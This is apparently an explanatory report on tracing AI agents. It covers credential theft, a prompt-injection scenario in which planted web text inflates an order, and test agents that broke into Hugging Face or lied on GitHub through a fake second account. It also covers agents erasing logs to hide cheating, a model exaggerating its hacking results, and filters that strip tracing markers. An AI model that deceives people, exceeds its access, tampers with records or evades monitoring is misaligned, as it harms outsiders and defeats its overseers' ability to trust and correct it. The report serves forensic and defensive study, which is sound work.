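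The theft also casts doubt on genuine transactions. Once the retailer announces that someone copied its issuing key in March, it could disown an unwanted order that its own agent placed in April. The signature alone no longer supports non-repudiation for that period, so the firm would need other evidence, such as the issuance log or a payment, to hold the retailer to the order.

### One credential for many agents

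A shared credential can cause trouble even if nobody steals it. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their own usernames and passwords, and run agents on their own computers with the same access they have. If an employee shared a login with the purchasing agent, the logistics firm's log would list the employee as the person who placed every order. After a mistake, the employee could blame the agent, and the log wouldn't show which of them had placed the order.

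If a dozen agents share a key, the supplier can learn from a signature only that one of them signed. Better cryptography doesn't change this, even if the key is kept in the best security chip available. If one agent misbehaves, its operator has to either revoke the key, which cuts off all twelve, or leave it active while looking for the agent responsible.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, which NIST says companies can already do with SPIFFE and OAuth. This is harder with consumers, because an online shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords until the secure method is also easy.

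### Revocation and warnings

The response to all these failures is to stop accepting the credential, but revocation happens only after someone notices a problem. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, 2025, 12 days after the first known theft, two days after the last, and three days after the intruder had finished with Cloudflare.

The victims learned even later that they needed to investigate. On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but didn't mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare had no indication until August 23 that the notice concerned its own data.

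The Shared Signals Framework, a set of standards for sending security warnings between companies, could speed this up. Kasselman and colleagues propose that any party to an agent's work subscribe to these warnings, which can indicate, for example, that someone may be replaying a token. The recipient would then end sessions, discard stored tokens or reduce the agent's permissions. Such a warning includes a reason, so Drift's customers would also have known to check their logs.

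But no one can send a signal until someone detects the theft. The Klue case suggests that customers can help detect it. The security company ReliaQuest noticed suspicious activity in its own account before anyone else and alerted Klue. It knew whom to contact because the activity came through Klue's integration.

### A genuine credential and a hostile instruction

Suppose instead that no credentials are stolen. The purchasing agent compares paper prices on the web, and someone has planted text on one page saying that the retailer's buying rules have changed and every order must now be for 4,000 cartons. The agent's program passes the page to the language model along with the employee's request for 400. Both arrive as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. If it follows the page, the agent orders 4,000.

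Attacks like this are called *prompt injection*. They are a form of the *confused deputy problem*, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into acting for them. Here, the person who planted the text can't order paper in the retailer's name, so they target the agent, which can.

Every check that the logistics firm makes will succeed. The workload credential is genuine, the proof token is new and addressed to the right service, and the delegation chain leads back to the employee. If the agent signed the body of the order, the signature matches, because the agent wrote 4,000. Signatures reveal changes made after signing, but the planted text misled the agent before it signed.

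Even the clues from the Drift case are missing, because the request comes from the usual machine and network address with the usual User-Agent header. Only the quantity is unusual, and a large order might be legitimate.

Keeping credentials away from the language model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, doesn't prevent a bad order, because the agent's program still signs the orders the model chooses. A limit of 400 cartons in the employee's authorization would be more effective, because the model can't change it. But the limit wouldn't stop planted text from changing the delivery address or the brand, unless the authorization covered those too.

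Unlike a stolen token, prompt injection leaves every link in the attribution chain from the request to the retailer intact, but the person who caused the order isn't in that chain. The best evidence against that person is the text the model read, since the web page might have changed by the time anyone looks. The retailer or its model vendor may have kept that text.

Agents can also misuse access without being misled by hostile text. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a weakness or use an abandoned credential it finds while pursuing its goal. The supplier would then see a valid credential presented by a real agent that had no right to use it.

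### When approval becomes a reflex

Asking the employee to confirm each order may stop both credential theft and prompt injection from succeeding. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which the authorization server sends the request to the employee's phone, so the agent never handles the employee's credentials. The attack fails if the employee sees "4,000 cartons" and refuses.

An agent might ask for approval too often. If it worked at the average rate of the Hugging Face intruder and needed approval for every action, it would send a request every 22 seconds. NIST compares the likely result, *consent fatigue*, to an existing attack in which a thief with a stolen password triggers login prompts on the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to stop them. Similarly, people who want their agents to keep working learn to click "allow".

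This also weakens the approval as evidence. A signed approval is equally valid whether the employee studied the order for a minute or tapped the button without looking. The retailer would struggle to deny that the employee had agreed if it was the only request that week, but if it was the 200th that day, the signature shows little more than that the employee had the phone. An authorization server could record how many requests each person receives, how long they take to answer and how often they refuse. Those records could help identify people who probably aren't reading the requests, such as someone who has approved 5,000 in a row, each within a second.

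Fewer approval requests would help. The employee could approve routine orders once, within fixed limits, and see a prompt only for unusual ones. NIST mentions a related idea that AI companies are working on, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. The employee would approve the plan before the agent has read any hostile pages, but the agent would stop whenever the task required something outside the plan.

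NIST also warns that an agent's requests for human input can become a way to collect passwords. An agent that gets a user's password this way can impersonate the user, and the record of approvals then no longer shows which actions were the user's own.

### Does identity fail when it matters most?

These cases are strong evidence that identity controls work for honest operators and fail against everyone else. The intruder's requests in the Drift case carried valid tokens, and a misled agent's signatures all verify. The name in the log belongs to someone who did nothing wrong, or at least didn't intend the result, so a supplier that treated a valid credential as proof of who acted would blame the wrong party in each case.

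The Drift case also supports the other conclusion, that identity narrows an investigation even when credentials are stolen. Because Drift had its own connection to each Salesforce account, customers could examine one integration's activity instead of all activity in August. Salesforce could disable one application and leave the rest running. If Cloudflare had used a single administrator password for all its integrations, its investigators would have had to consider every vendor that knew it.

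Better credentials narrow the list of suspects further. With a static API key, the suspects include anyone who has ever seen it. A one-hour bearer token limits them to people who could have obtained a copy in that hour. If the token also requires a private key in a security chip, the suspects are those who could use a particular machine at a particular time. The supplier has to record which kind of credential it accepted, or an investigator can't rule anyone out.

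In the Drift case, the stolen credentials led investigators to the company that had lost them, not to the person who took them. That was still enough to end the thefts, and it would have helped more if someone had looked at the logs a week earlier. Identity may be more useful after prompt injection, even though every check passes. The credential leads to the logistics agent, and the delegation chain leads to the purchasing agent. If the retailer can find the right run, the records of that run may contain the planted text and the address of the page it came from.

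## How were the agents behind two incidents in July 2026 traced?

In July 2026, two organizations found that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified them as its own only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, caught agents targeting software developers and recognized them almost immediately as its own. The agents in both incidents did not show their targets an identity that led to the operator.

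### An intruder without a name

Between July 11 and 13, an intruder used leaked credentials and software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. It copied more credentials, some private data and four code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that worked through many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to use a framework for security research. The company didn't know which model powered the agents, but suggested it might have been either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

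Both suggestions were wrong. OpenAI later said in a technical report that most of the activity came from a research model that only a few of its employees used. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Outsiders had never interacted with the research model, so they couldn't have recognized it by its behavior.

Hugging Face's main evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to analyze it, and they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials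 in-house.

Hugging Face learned from this analysis what the intruder had done but not who ran it. Network addresses were of limited use because the agents had relayed traffic through other people's systems, so an investigator following the addresses would have reached the companies running those systems first. The systems included a customer's container at the cloud company Modal and public services for testing web requests and taking screenshots of websites.

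### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.) Together the two companies held most of the evidence, but they had no reason yet to compare it.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about an internal server running Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI let its test agents use this server to install tools without direct internet access. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and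 OpenAI says this attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

On July 20, investigators followed a file to an account on a storage platform run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had been keeping stolen material there. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

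| Evidence | Who had it | What it showed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the intruder's actions | Hugging Face, by July 16 | What the intruder did, but not for whom |
| Two stolen credentials | Both companies, which matched them on July 20 | That both were probably looking at the same theft |
| Storage account at Organization 1 | Both companies, which matched it on July 20 | That the same party had probably used it in both places |
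| Name of OpenAI's server | Hugging Face, which reported it on July 20 | That OpenAI was involved, perhaps only as another victim |
| Records of the test runs | OpenAI | Which agents and models took which actions |

OpenAI's own records showed its agents collecting and using the credentials. This let it rule out an outside intruder who had stolen from both companies and stored everything in one account, which the matches alone could not do. OpenAI could also trace individual acts to a particular model. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent had used a stolen credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

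Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story came across. But OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face had published its description of the intruder before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI could have made the connection sooner. On June 27, its staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were misusing Artifactory, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, and OpenAI put a rebuilt version into service the next day. By July 8, agents had found another way to reach the internet through it.

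Hugging Face's disclosure came 11 days after the discovery on July 5. It described AI agents using what looked like a security-research framework. OpenAI had recently seen its own agents attack a server during a security test, so anyone who knew both facts had good reason to check for a connection. But OpenAI says the leaders of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication with each other, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

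### Whose names were in the logs

The agents mostly used other people's identities. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and shared them with other agents. The credential for the storage account came from a public archive of pasted text. An investigator who trusted the account names would have suspected the customers whose credentials had leaked.

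The storage account helped solve the case because both companies had recorded it and could use it to connect their investigations. This worked even though the account's owner had nothing to do with the agents.

Names became less reliable once the agents were inside Hugging Face. They took production credentials, forged a token with the company's signing material and used a stolen key to add an outside machine to its private network, which got them past network restrictions on its code repositories. Okta had avoided the Drift theft by accepting a token only from certain addresses, but a similar rule is much weaker if an intruder can join the trusted network.

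Many of OpenAI's own research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, so OpenAI couldn't distinguish one agent run from another. It removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. Two days later, agents were exchanging messages again through a part of the server that, according to Willison, required no login. Removing a shared credential helps attribution only if each workload gets its own and the server requires it.

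The agents exchanged these messages on an improvised message board, where they also shared credentials, so one run could use a credential that another had stolen. On July 19, agents running a different research model found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators who looked only at the later run would have seen the misuse but not the theft.

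### Two accounts on GitHub

AISI's agents were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the model vendors' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

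In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent, using the account miraholt31, replied that the code was harmless. It then created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to support the first. Demir began to doubt his warning but stood by it, and the project's creator rejected the code.

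The agent kept trying for 34 hours and rewrote its submission's history to remove the evidence, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Demir told Reuters that the other party seemed human "because it was clearly lying to me."

AISI's investigation began with an alert from its own security monitoring, which flagged data leaving a test system through Tor on the morning of July 28. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, but AISI could still see that the traffic came from one of its own machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

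AISI knew from the start who operated the agent, because it was running on AISI's machines, but it had to find the victims. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the damage and had to find out who operated the agent responsible.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. As with the credentials on OpenAI's message board, an account name did not reliably identify which run had acted.

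### How the project found out

Demir learned from AISI that the accounts belonged to an AI agent. AISI says it notified GitHub before publishing its report on August 4 and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had interacted with. The people involved therefore probably learned between July 28 and August 4 who was responsible. Neither the report nor Reuters gives an exact date, and Reuters couldn't reach the project's creator.

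The August 4 disclosure didn't name Demir or the project, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Reuters published both names on August 20, after checking Demir's account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

By then, GitHub had suspended the fake accounts and worked with AISI to remove material the agent had left. The cleanup protected other users, but it forced outsiders to rely on archived copies to check what had happened.

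In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why the agent had acted this way, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. For the technical paper behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The run records are therefore better evidence of what the agent did than of why.

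### What better identity would have changed

Both organizations' main remedies were tighter network limits and closer monitoring, not agent identity. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Better identity controls might still have shortened the search.

If each test workload had used a **unique credential** for Artifactory, the OpenAI staff who responded in June and early July could have seen more quickly which runs were misusing the server. This would have worked only until the agents gained administrator control and could create accounts and forge tokens. On July 20 alone, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. Hugging Face wouldn't have benefited directly, since the agents had no reason to show it an OpenAI credential. AISI could already tell its runs apart.

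**Logs of outbound traffic** could have saved more time. OpenAI's network controls were partly meant to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", and OpenAI later reconstructed some outgoing requests to the minute. If staff had searched on July 17 for traffic to Hugging Face, they might have found the connection three days earlier. The relays would have hidden some of that traffic, because a request made through a screenshot service would look like a visit to that service.

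Such logs also have to be kept where the agents can't change or delete them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating. It also saw them try to falsify the record of their tool use, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors relied on.

Sender-constrained tokens would have made the 14 leaked credentials useless without the matching private keys. That might have prevented the break-in or only delayed it, because the agents could have tried to register new accounts, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub. Hugging Face would then have started its search with an unfamiliar account instead of a real customer's. But constrained tokens wouldn't have stopped the agents from forging new tokens once they had the signing material.

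An agent that signs its own requests can easily leave out the signature, so an operator could have a gateway sign everything that leaves its network. In the OpenAI case, the gateway would also have had to sign traffic leaving through Artifactory, which the agents used to get around the outbound controls. A request made through a screenshot service would still have reached Hugging Face without OpenAI's signature, because the service sends its own.

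Verified operators might have made more difference on GitHub. If the site had shown that one operator controlled both accounts, Lena Brandt's support would have been worthless. The agent might have looked for a way around verification too. It had already failed GitHub's test for automated sign-ups when using Tor, and then switched to another proxy, where the test didn't appear. Demir's warning worked without any of this because it was based on what the code did, not on who wrote it.

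A reporting channel between companies would probably have been the easiest improvement. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and storage account by July 17, and had sent them to OpenAI when the two companies were in contact, OpenAI could have recognized its own server that day. With a standing channel, victims could routinely send such details to AI companies and cloud providers, which would search their records for a match.

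The agents couldn't easily have bypassed that exchange, but an operator can refuse to search or withhold what it finds. Even a willing company may overlook its own agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover this until August because its first search missed some of the transcripts.

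## How can an agent be traced when it presents no identity of its own?

Suppose an unknown agent keeps ordering 4,000 cartons from the paper supplier's online shop. It opens a new customer account each time, gives a false address and never pays. Its requests are unsigned and come from changing network addresses. The supplier can log everything the agent does in the shop, but it can't trace the operator from that log.

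If the agent uses a hosted language model, the model vendor's logs link the shop pages the agent read to the operator's account, but the vendor can't tell which session a complaint is about. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match a complaint to its session.

### Marking what the agent reads

Their method uses a *marker* (they call it a canary), which is distinctive content that an investigator puts where the agent will read it. For the fake paper orders, it could work like this:

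1. The supplier reports the orders to an *authority*, such as a police force, that has registered with model vendors in advance.
2. The authority creates a marker, such as a random code, and the supplier adds it to the page that the agent sees after ordering.
3. The shop's software records when the agent loads that page.
4. The authority sends the marker and the time to every participating vendor, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
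5. Each vendor searches the text that its models received around that time.
6. A vendor that finds the marker can identify the session and the account. It can then warn or suspend the operator or, where the law allows, give the account details to the authority.

The marker resembles the planted text in a prompt injection, but it contains no instructions. The vendor finds it by searching the model's input, so the model doesn't have to obey or repeat it. Watermarking instead hides a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. A watermark might show which model wrote a scam message, but not which customer was using the model.

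The authority can place a marker most easily if the agent answers messages, as a scam agent does. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. This is easy if the agent keeps visiting the same shop or works its way through a company's staff list, but harder if it only favors a certain kind of target. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully test this indirect approach.

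Vendors would accept requests only from registered authorities and would record each request. Without this rule, a stalker could send a marked message to someone's agent and ask the vendor who owns the agent.

### Markers that are costly to remove

A *lexical marker* is an exact sequence of characters that the vendor finds by ordinary text search. One marker is enough to trace the agent if its operator isn't trying to hide. This includes accidents, such as when a badly configured price-checking agent sends another company millions of requests an hour.

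An operator who wants to stay hidden may use a filter to delete or reword text before it reaches the model, and this could destroy an exact code. A *semantic marker* can survive rewording because it is a recognizable meaning, style or structure, such as a customer's manner of speaking or a web page that reads like a charity's. The vendor detects it with a trained classifier.

The method works best with markers that the agent needs for its task. For example, an agent that breaks into computer networks has to read filenames to find its way around. In a phone scam, the agent has to respond to the victim's mood to keep their trust, so the mood can be a semantic marker. The filter can't distinguish a marker from ordinary content of the same kind, or an investigator from an ordinary victim, so it would have to alter this content in every conversation, which should make the agent worse at its task.

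A single semantic marker, such as an angry customer, appears in too many unrelated sessions to be distinctive. The authority therefore draws several markers at random from a prepared list, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least a certain number of them. Chocron and colleagues check each candidate marker for the list against 500 ordinary texts or pages. They exclude very rare markers, which would look suspicious, and very common ones, which would reveal little.

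The random draw offers some protection even if the operator has the list. One of the paper's lists contains 28 kinds of web page. Suppose the authority draws five and requires two for a match, while the operator's filter completely removes 14 of the 28. The search fails only if at least four of the five are among those 14:

```
P(no match) = [C(14,4) × C(14,1) + C(14,5)] / C(28,5)
            = 16,016 / 98,280
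            ≈ 16%
```

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The filter would have to remove 27 of the 28 to be certain of avoiding a match. The formula doesn't show how much this would harm the agent, so Chocron and colleagues had to test it by experiment.

### What the experiments found

They tested three kinds of agent, and changed some of the tests when they revised the paper later in 2026. These are the main results from the earlier version:

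| Test | Markers placed | Markers needed | Found without a filter | Found despite a filter | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1 code | 1 | Nearly 100% | About 20% | Nearly 0% |
| Chats | 20 semantic | 7 | Nearly 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 semantic | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 semantic | 1 | 100% | 100% | Nearly 0% |

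A language model wrote the chats, based on 21 harmless scenarios and 21 malicious ones. The filter, another small model, reworded the messages and removed or altered most codes, even though it was instructed to keep reference codes unchanged.

The web tests used 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Many agents simplify a page before the model reads it, which can remove a marker unintentionally. In the harshest of seven ordinary simplification methods, a language model first extracts the page's content. An order confirmation code in the visible text survived this extraction 80% of the time, but one in a hidden comment survived only 2.5% of the time.

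In the hacking exercises, an agent had to break into 15 practice websites and find a hidden piece of text on each. When the markers were codes, the agent succeeded in 4 of 45 runs with a filter that checked for them and in 23 of 45 without the filter. Chocron and colleagues consider this the clearest evidence that hiding makes an agent less successful.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the filter, which ruined most of the runs, still let through 77% of the codes in filenames. Much of the damage may therefore have come from clumsy rewriting rather than from removing markers. With semantic markers, the filter reduced the agent's success rate only from 42% to 31%. Tracing still worked, since the vendor could find at least two of the five markers in over 90% of runs. The agent ran on a small model with nine billion parameters, and the paper concedes that it tests few model families,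 so it remains unknown how much performance a well-funded operator would lose by hiding.

The revised version adds a filter that has access to the full list of markers but not to the authority's selection from it. The test used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. When each marked conversation contained nine markers, the vendor found 92% of the marked conversations if it required at least two markers and 47% if it required at least four. When each contained three markers and the vendor required at least two, it found 20%.

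### How many innocent sessions would match?

A long random code almost never appears in an unrelated session, however many sessions the vendor searches. Semantic markers do appear in unrelated sessions, so a larger search produces more false matches.

Suppose a vendor has 200,000 sessions open at any moment, and 10,000 new ones start every minute. A one-minute search window then covers 210,000 sessions, and a one-hour window covers 800,000. The authority has placed nine semantic markers. As in the revised chat test, the classifier wrongly detects each marker in 0.5% of unrelated sessions. If these errors are independent, the chance that an unrelated session matches at least *m* markers is:

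```
P(m or more) = sum, for i from m to 9, of
               C(9,i) × 0.005^i × 0.995^(9−i)
```

This is 0.088% for two markers and 0.0000077% for four. Multiplying by the number of sessions gives the expected false matches:

| Markers required | Chance of finding the right session, despite the informed filter | False matches in one minute | False matches in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 92% | About 185 | About 703 |
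| 4 of 9 | 47% | About 0.02 | About 0.06 |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false matches, but it misses the agent more than half the time. The longer window nearly quadruples the false matches without making the right session any easier to find. The supplier therefore benefits from recording exactly when the agent loaded the page.

Real results would probably be worse, because errors tend to occur together. For example, a formal business letter might set off the detectors for three formal styles at once. Chocron and colleagues caution that the frequency of each property doesn't determine how often several occur in the same session.

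At this vendor, the 1% false match rate from the first chat test would mean 2,100 false matches in the one-minute window. The web test found no false matches in 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 2,300, which would mean 90 false matches here.

The paper therefore proposes a ranked list for people to review rather than automatic penalties. A reviewer could quickly discard sessions that have nothing to do with paper, but this means reading the text of customers who did nothing wrong, a privacy problem discussed in a later section. The authority could also wait for the next fake order, draw new markers and keep only the accounts that match both times.

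The search itself should be practical for lexical markers. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model receives, was about twice as fast as searching characters. The largest test was a sixteenth of the size of the one-minute window above, but a vendor can divide the work among many machines. For semantic markers, the vendor would also have to run a classifier on every session and keep the classifier's inputs ready, work that the timing test doesn't include.

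### What has to be in place

The authority depends on the vendor to search honestly and not to warn the operator. Chocron and colleagues assume it will do both, because a vendor that cheated would face serious legal and commercial consequences. This is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small one in a country whose courts the authority can't reach.

Even a truthful "no match" doesn't show that the operator is innocent, because the agent may use a different vendor or a filter may have removed the marker.

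The vendor must also still have the logs. If it deletes model inputs after 30 days, a request on day 31 will be too late, and some customers may have contracts under which the vendor stores no inputs at all. Semantic searches are even more urgent if the vendor keeps the classifier's inputs only briefly.

The method can still work after an agent has stopped. An authority can't add a marker to a page the agent has already read, but Chocron and colleagues allow a lexical marker to be text that was already there, provided it is long enough to be unique within the search window. The supplier's shop gave every fake order its own confirmation number. If the supplier kept those numbers and the times, a vendor that still had its logs could search for them weeks later. The supplier can prepare for this without knowing an attack is coming, by including a long random code in every order confirmation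 and saving a copy.

### Models without a vendor

If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the marker still reaches the model, but only the operator has a log of it. If the operator rents the machines, the hosting company has a customer record and perhaps a payment record, but normally no log of the model's input. The authority would first have to identify the hosting company without help from the marker.

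Using an open-weight model doesn't by itself cause this gap, because many operators pay a company to run the model, and that company can log and search the calls like any other vendor.

Opinions differ on how often serious attackers can do without a model vendor. Chocron and colleagues argue that the abilities most useful for attacks remain concentrated in hosted models, and that attackers accept depending on a vendor to get them. Uren (2026), in a June Lawfare newsletter, argues that freely available open-weight models have caught up with hosted ones.

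Recent attacks suggest that many attackers don't need the best model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC largely attributes the attacks' low cost to automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also says the attackers exploit no new weaknesses. A cheap model running on an attacker's own computer may be good enough to find an unprotected server, and marker-based tracing doesn't work on such a model.

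### Resold and stolen accounts

When an operator uses a reseller, the agent's calls still reach a vendor. As with LLM-jacking, the vendor can find the right session but not the operator, because the account belongs to the reseller or to someone whose key the reseller stole.

The search is still useful because the vendor can block the account, which stops the agent until its operator buys access elsewhere. But this also cuts off the reseller's other customers, some of whom may have thought the service was legitimate. To identify the operator, the authority needs the reseller's customer records, and someone who sells access illegally has good reason not to keep any. If there are no records, a payment to the reseller might be the only remaining lead.

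### A case that began with the vendor

A vendor can also discover misuse from its own records, without a marker or a complaint. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

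The group had told Claude that its members worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defenses. It also split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

From the pace and volume of requests in the account records, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the group's tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The evidence also suggested that the group handed its access to other teams afterwards.

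The report is much less specific about the people. Anthropic could see only what they did with Claude. It calls them a Chinese state-sponsored group, labeled GTG-1002, but names no individuals and doesn't say who registered the accounts. It also doesn't explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state, so readers can't judge that link.

The model's own statements were also an unreliable record of the damage. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator relying only on the model's output might have counted break-ins that never happened. The vendor needs the victims' logs to rule those out.

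In other cases, Anthropic has been able to say more about who ran an operation. According to CyberScoop, the operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates to produce software exploits.

One organization may also be behind many accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Alibaba allegedly wanted to train its own models on Claude's answers. A marker in one of those exchanges would have led to a single account, and Anthropic would have needed other evidence to connect it with the rest.

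An operator can also split the work between vendors. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who reportedly used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Neither company's logs would have shown the whole attack, so investigators would have had to search both and match the results.

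## What must records contain for investigators to rebuild what happened?

Investigators can match logs from different companies only if each company records enough at the time, and many don't. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of cyberattack investigations in general, found that missing log data was one of the main reasons investigations failed. Missing data is also a problem for agent applications, which often log few of the functions their code calls, according to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026). Developers may not foresee which calls will matter, or someone may turn off full logging because it slows the system down or records private data.

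### The fields and the questions they answer

A useful record of an agent's action has about nine fields, which the table below compares with two proposals. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records in the July 2026 version of their draft. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a fuller record as part of a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run.

| Field | Question it answers | In the draft's minimum? | In SARC's record? |
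|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and run identifier | Which agent acted, and during which task? | Agent, plus an identifier for the request or transaction | Agent only |
| Principal | On whose behalf? | Yes, if there is one | Yes |
| Delegation chain | Through whom did the authority pass? | No | Yes |
| Credential identifier | Which token or key did the agent use? | No | No |
| Tool and parameters | What exactly did it ask for? | Tool and action | Tool and action |
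| Policy decision | Which rules allowed or blocked it? | The decision | Each rule checked, with its outcome |
| Model version | Which model chose the action? | No | No |
| Time | When did it happen? | Yes | No |
| Result | What changed? | No | Yes, as the state before and after |

The draft's minimum also includes any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any revocation with its cause. But a record that met this minimum could read "create order, allowed" and leave out the 4,000 cartons. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a whole task, including its intermediate calls and results, which would require more than the minimum fields. They advise logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token.

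Besanson's record includes the authority that remains after combining the limits of everyone in the chain. If the retailer authorized 400 cartons and the logistics firm lets its agent order up to 1,000, the record would show a limit of 400. The record also distinguishes the agent that chose an action from the agent that carried it out. But without a time or credential identifier, investigators would struggle to match the record to the supplier's log.

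Besanson also wrote a program that checks such records against a system's declared rules without access to the model. It found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, each with 1,000 orders. The simulation produced the records, so this is evidence that software can check the format, but not that a real company's records would be accurate.

Companies should also record what the agent read. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* describes investigators looking for the function call that first brought malicious content into an application. If someone planted malicious text on a web page, investigators would look for the call that fetched the page. They can't find that call if the company logged only its orders.

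### Agents that start other agents

Besanson warns of *attribution dilution*, in which the log names an agent for every action, but after several handovers between agents nobody can trace the action to the original principal. The proposed remedy is to store the records as a tree, with each agent's records attached to the step that called it. A summary such as "the agent decided to order 4,000 cartons" would lose that link. The nested actor fields in a token help, but cover only the path that led to one request.

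Labels in a log can also mislead. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can start sub-agents. In a sub-agent's transcript, instructions from the parent agent are labeled "user", so an investigator could mistake them for a person's. The recorded session identifiers link the two agents. The sub-agent's transcript often stays on disk after a cleanup removes it from the list of sessions.

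The OpenClaw study recommends first building a timeline of tool calls, file operations and network requests, without trying to explain them. It also recommends comparing different records of the same run. If a tool call appears in the program's logs but not in the session transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

### Making later edits visible

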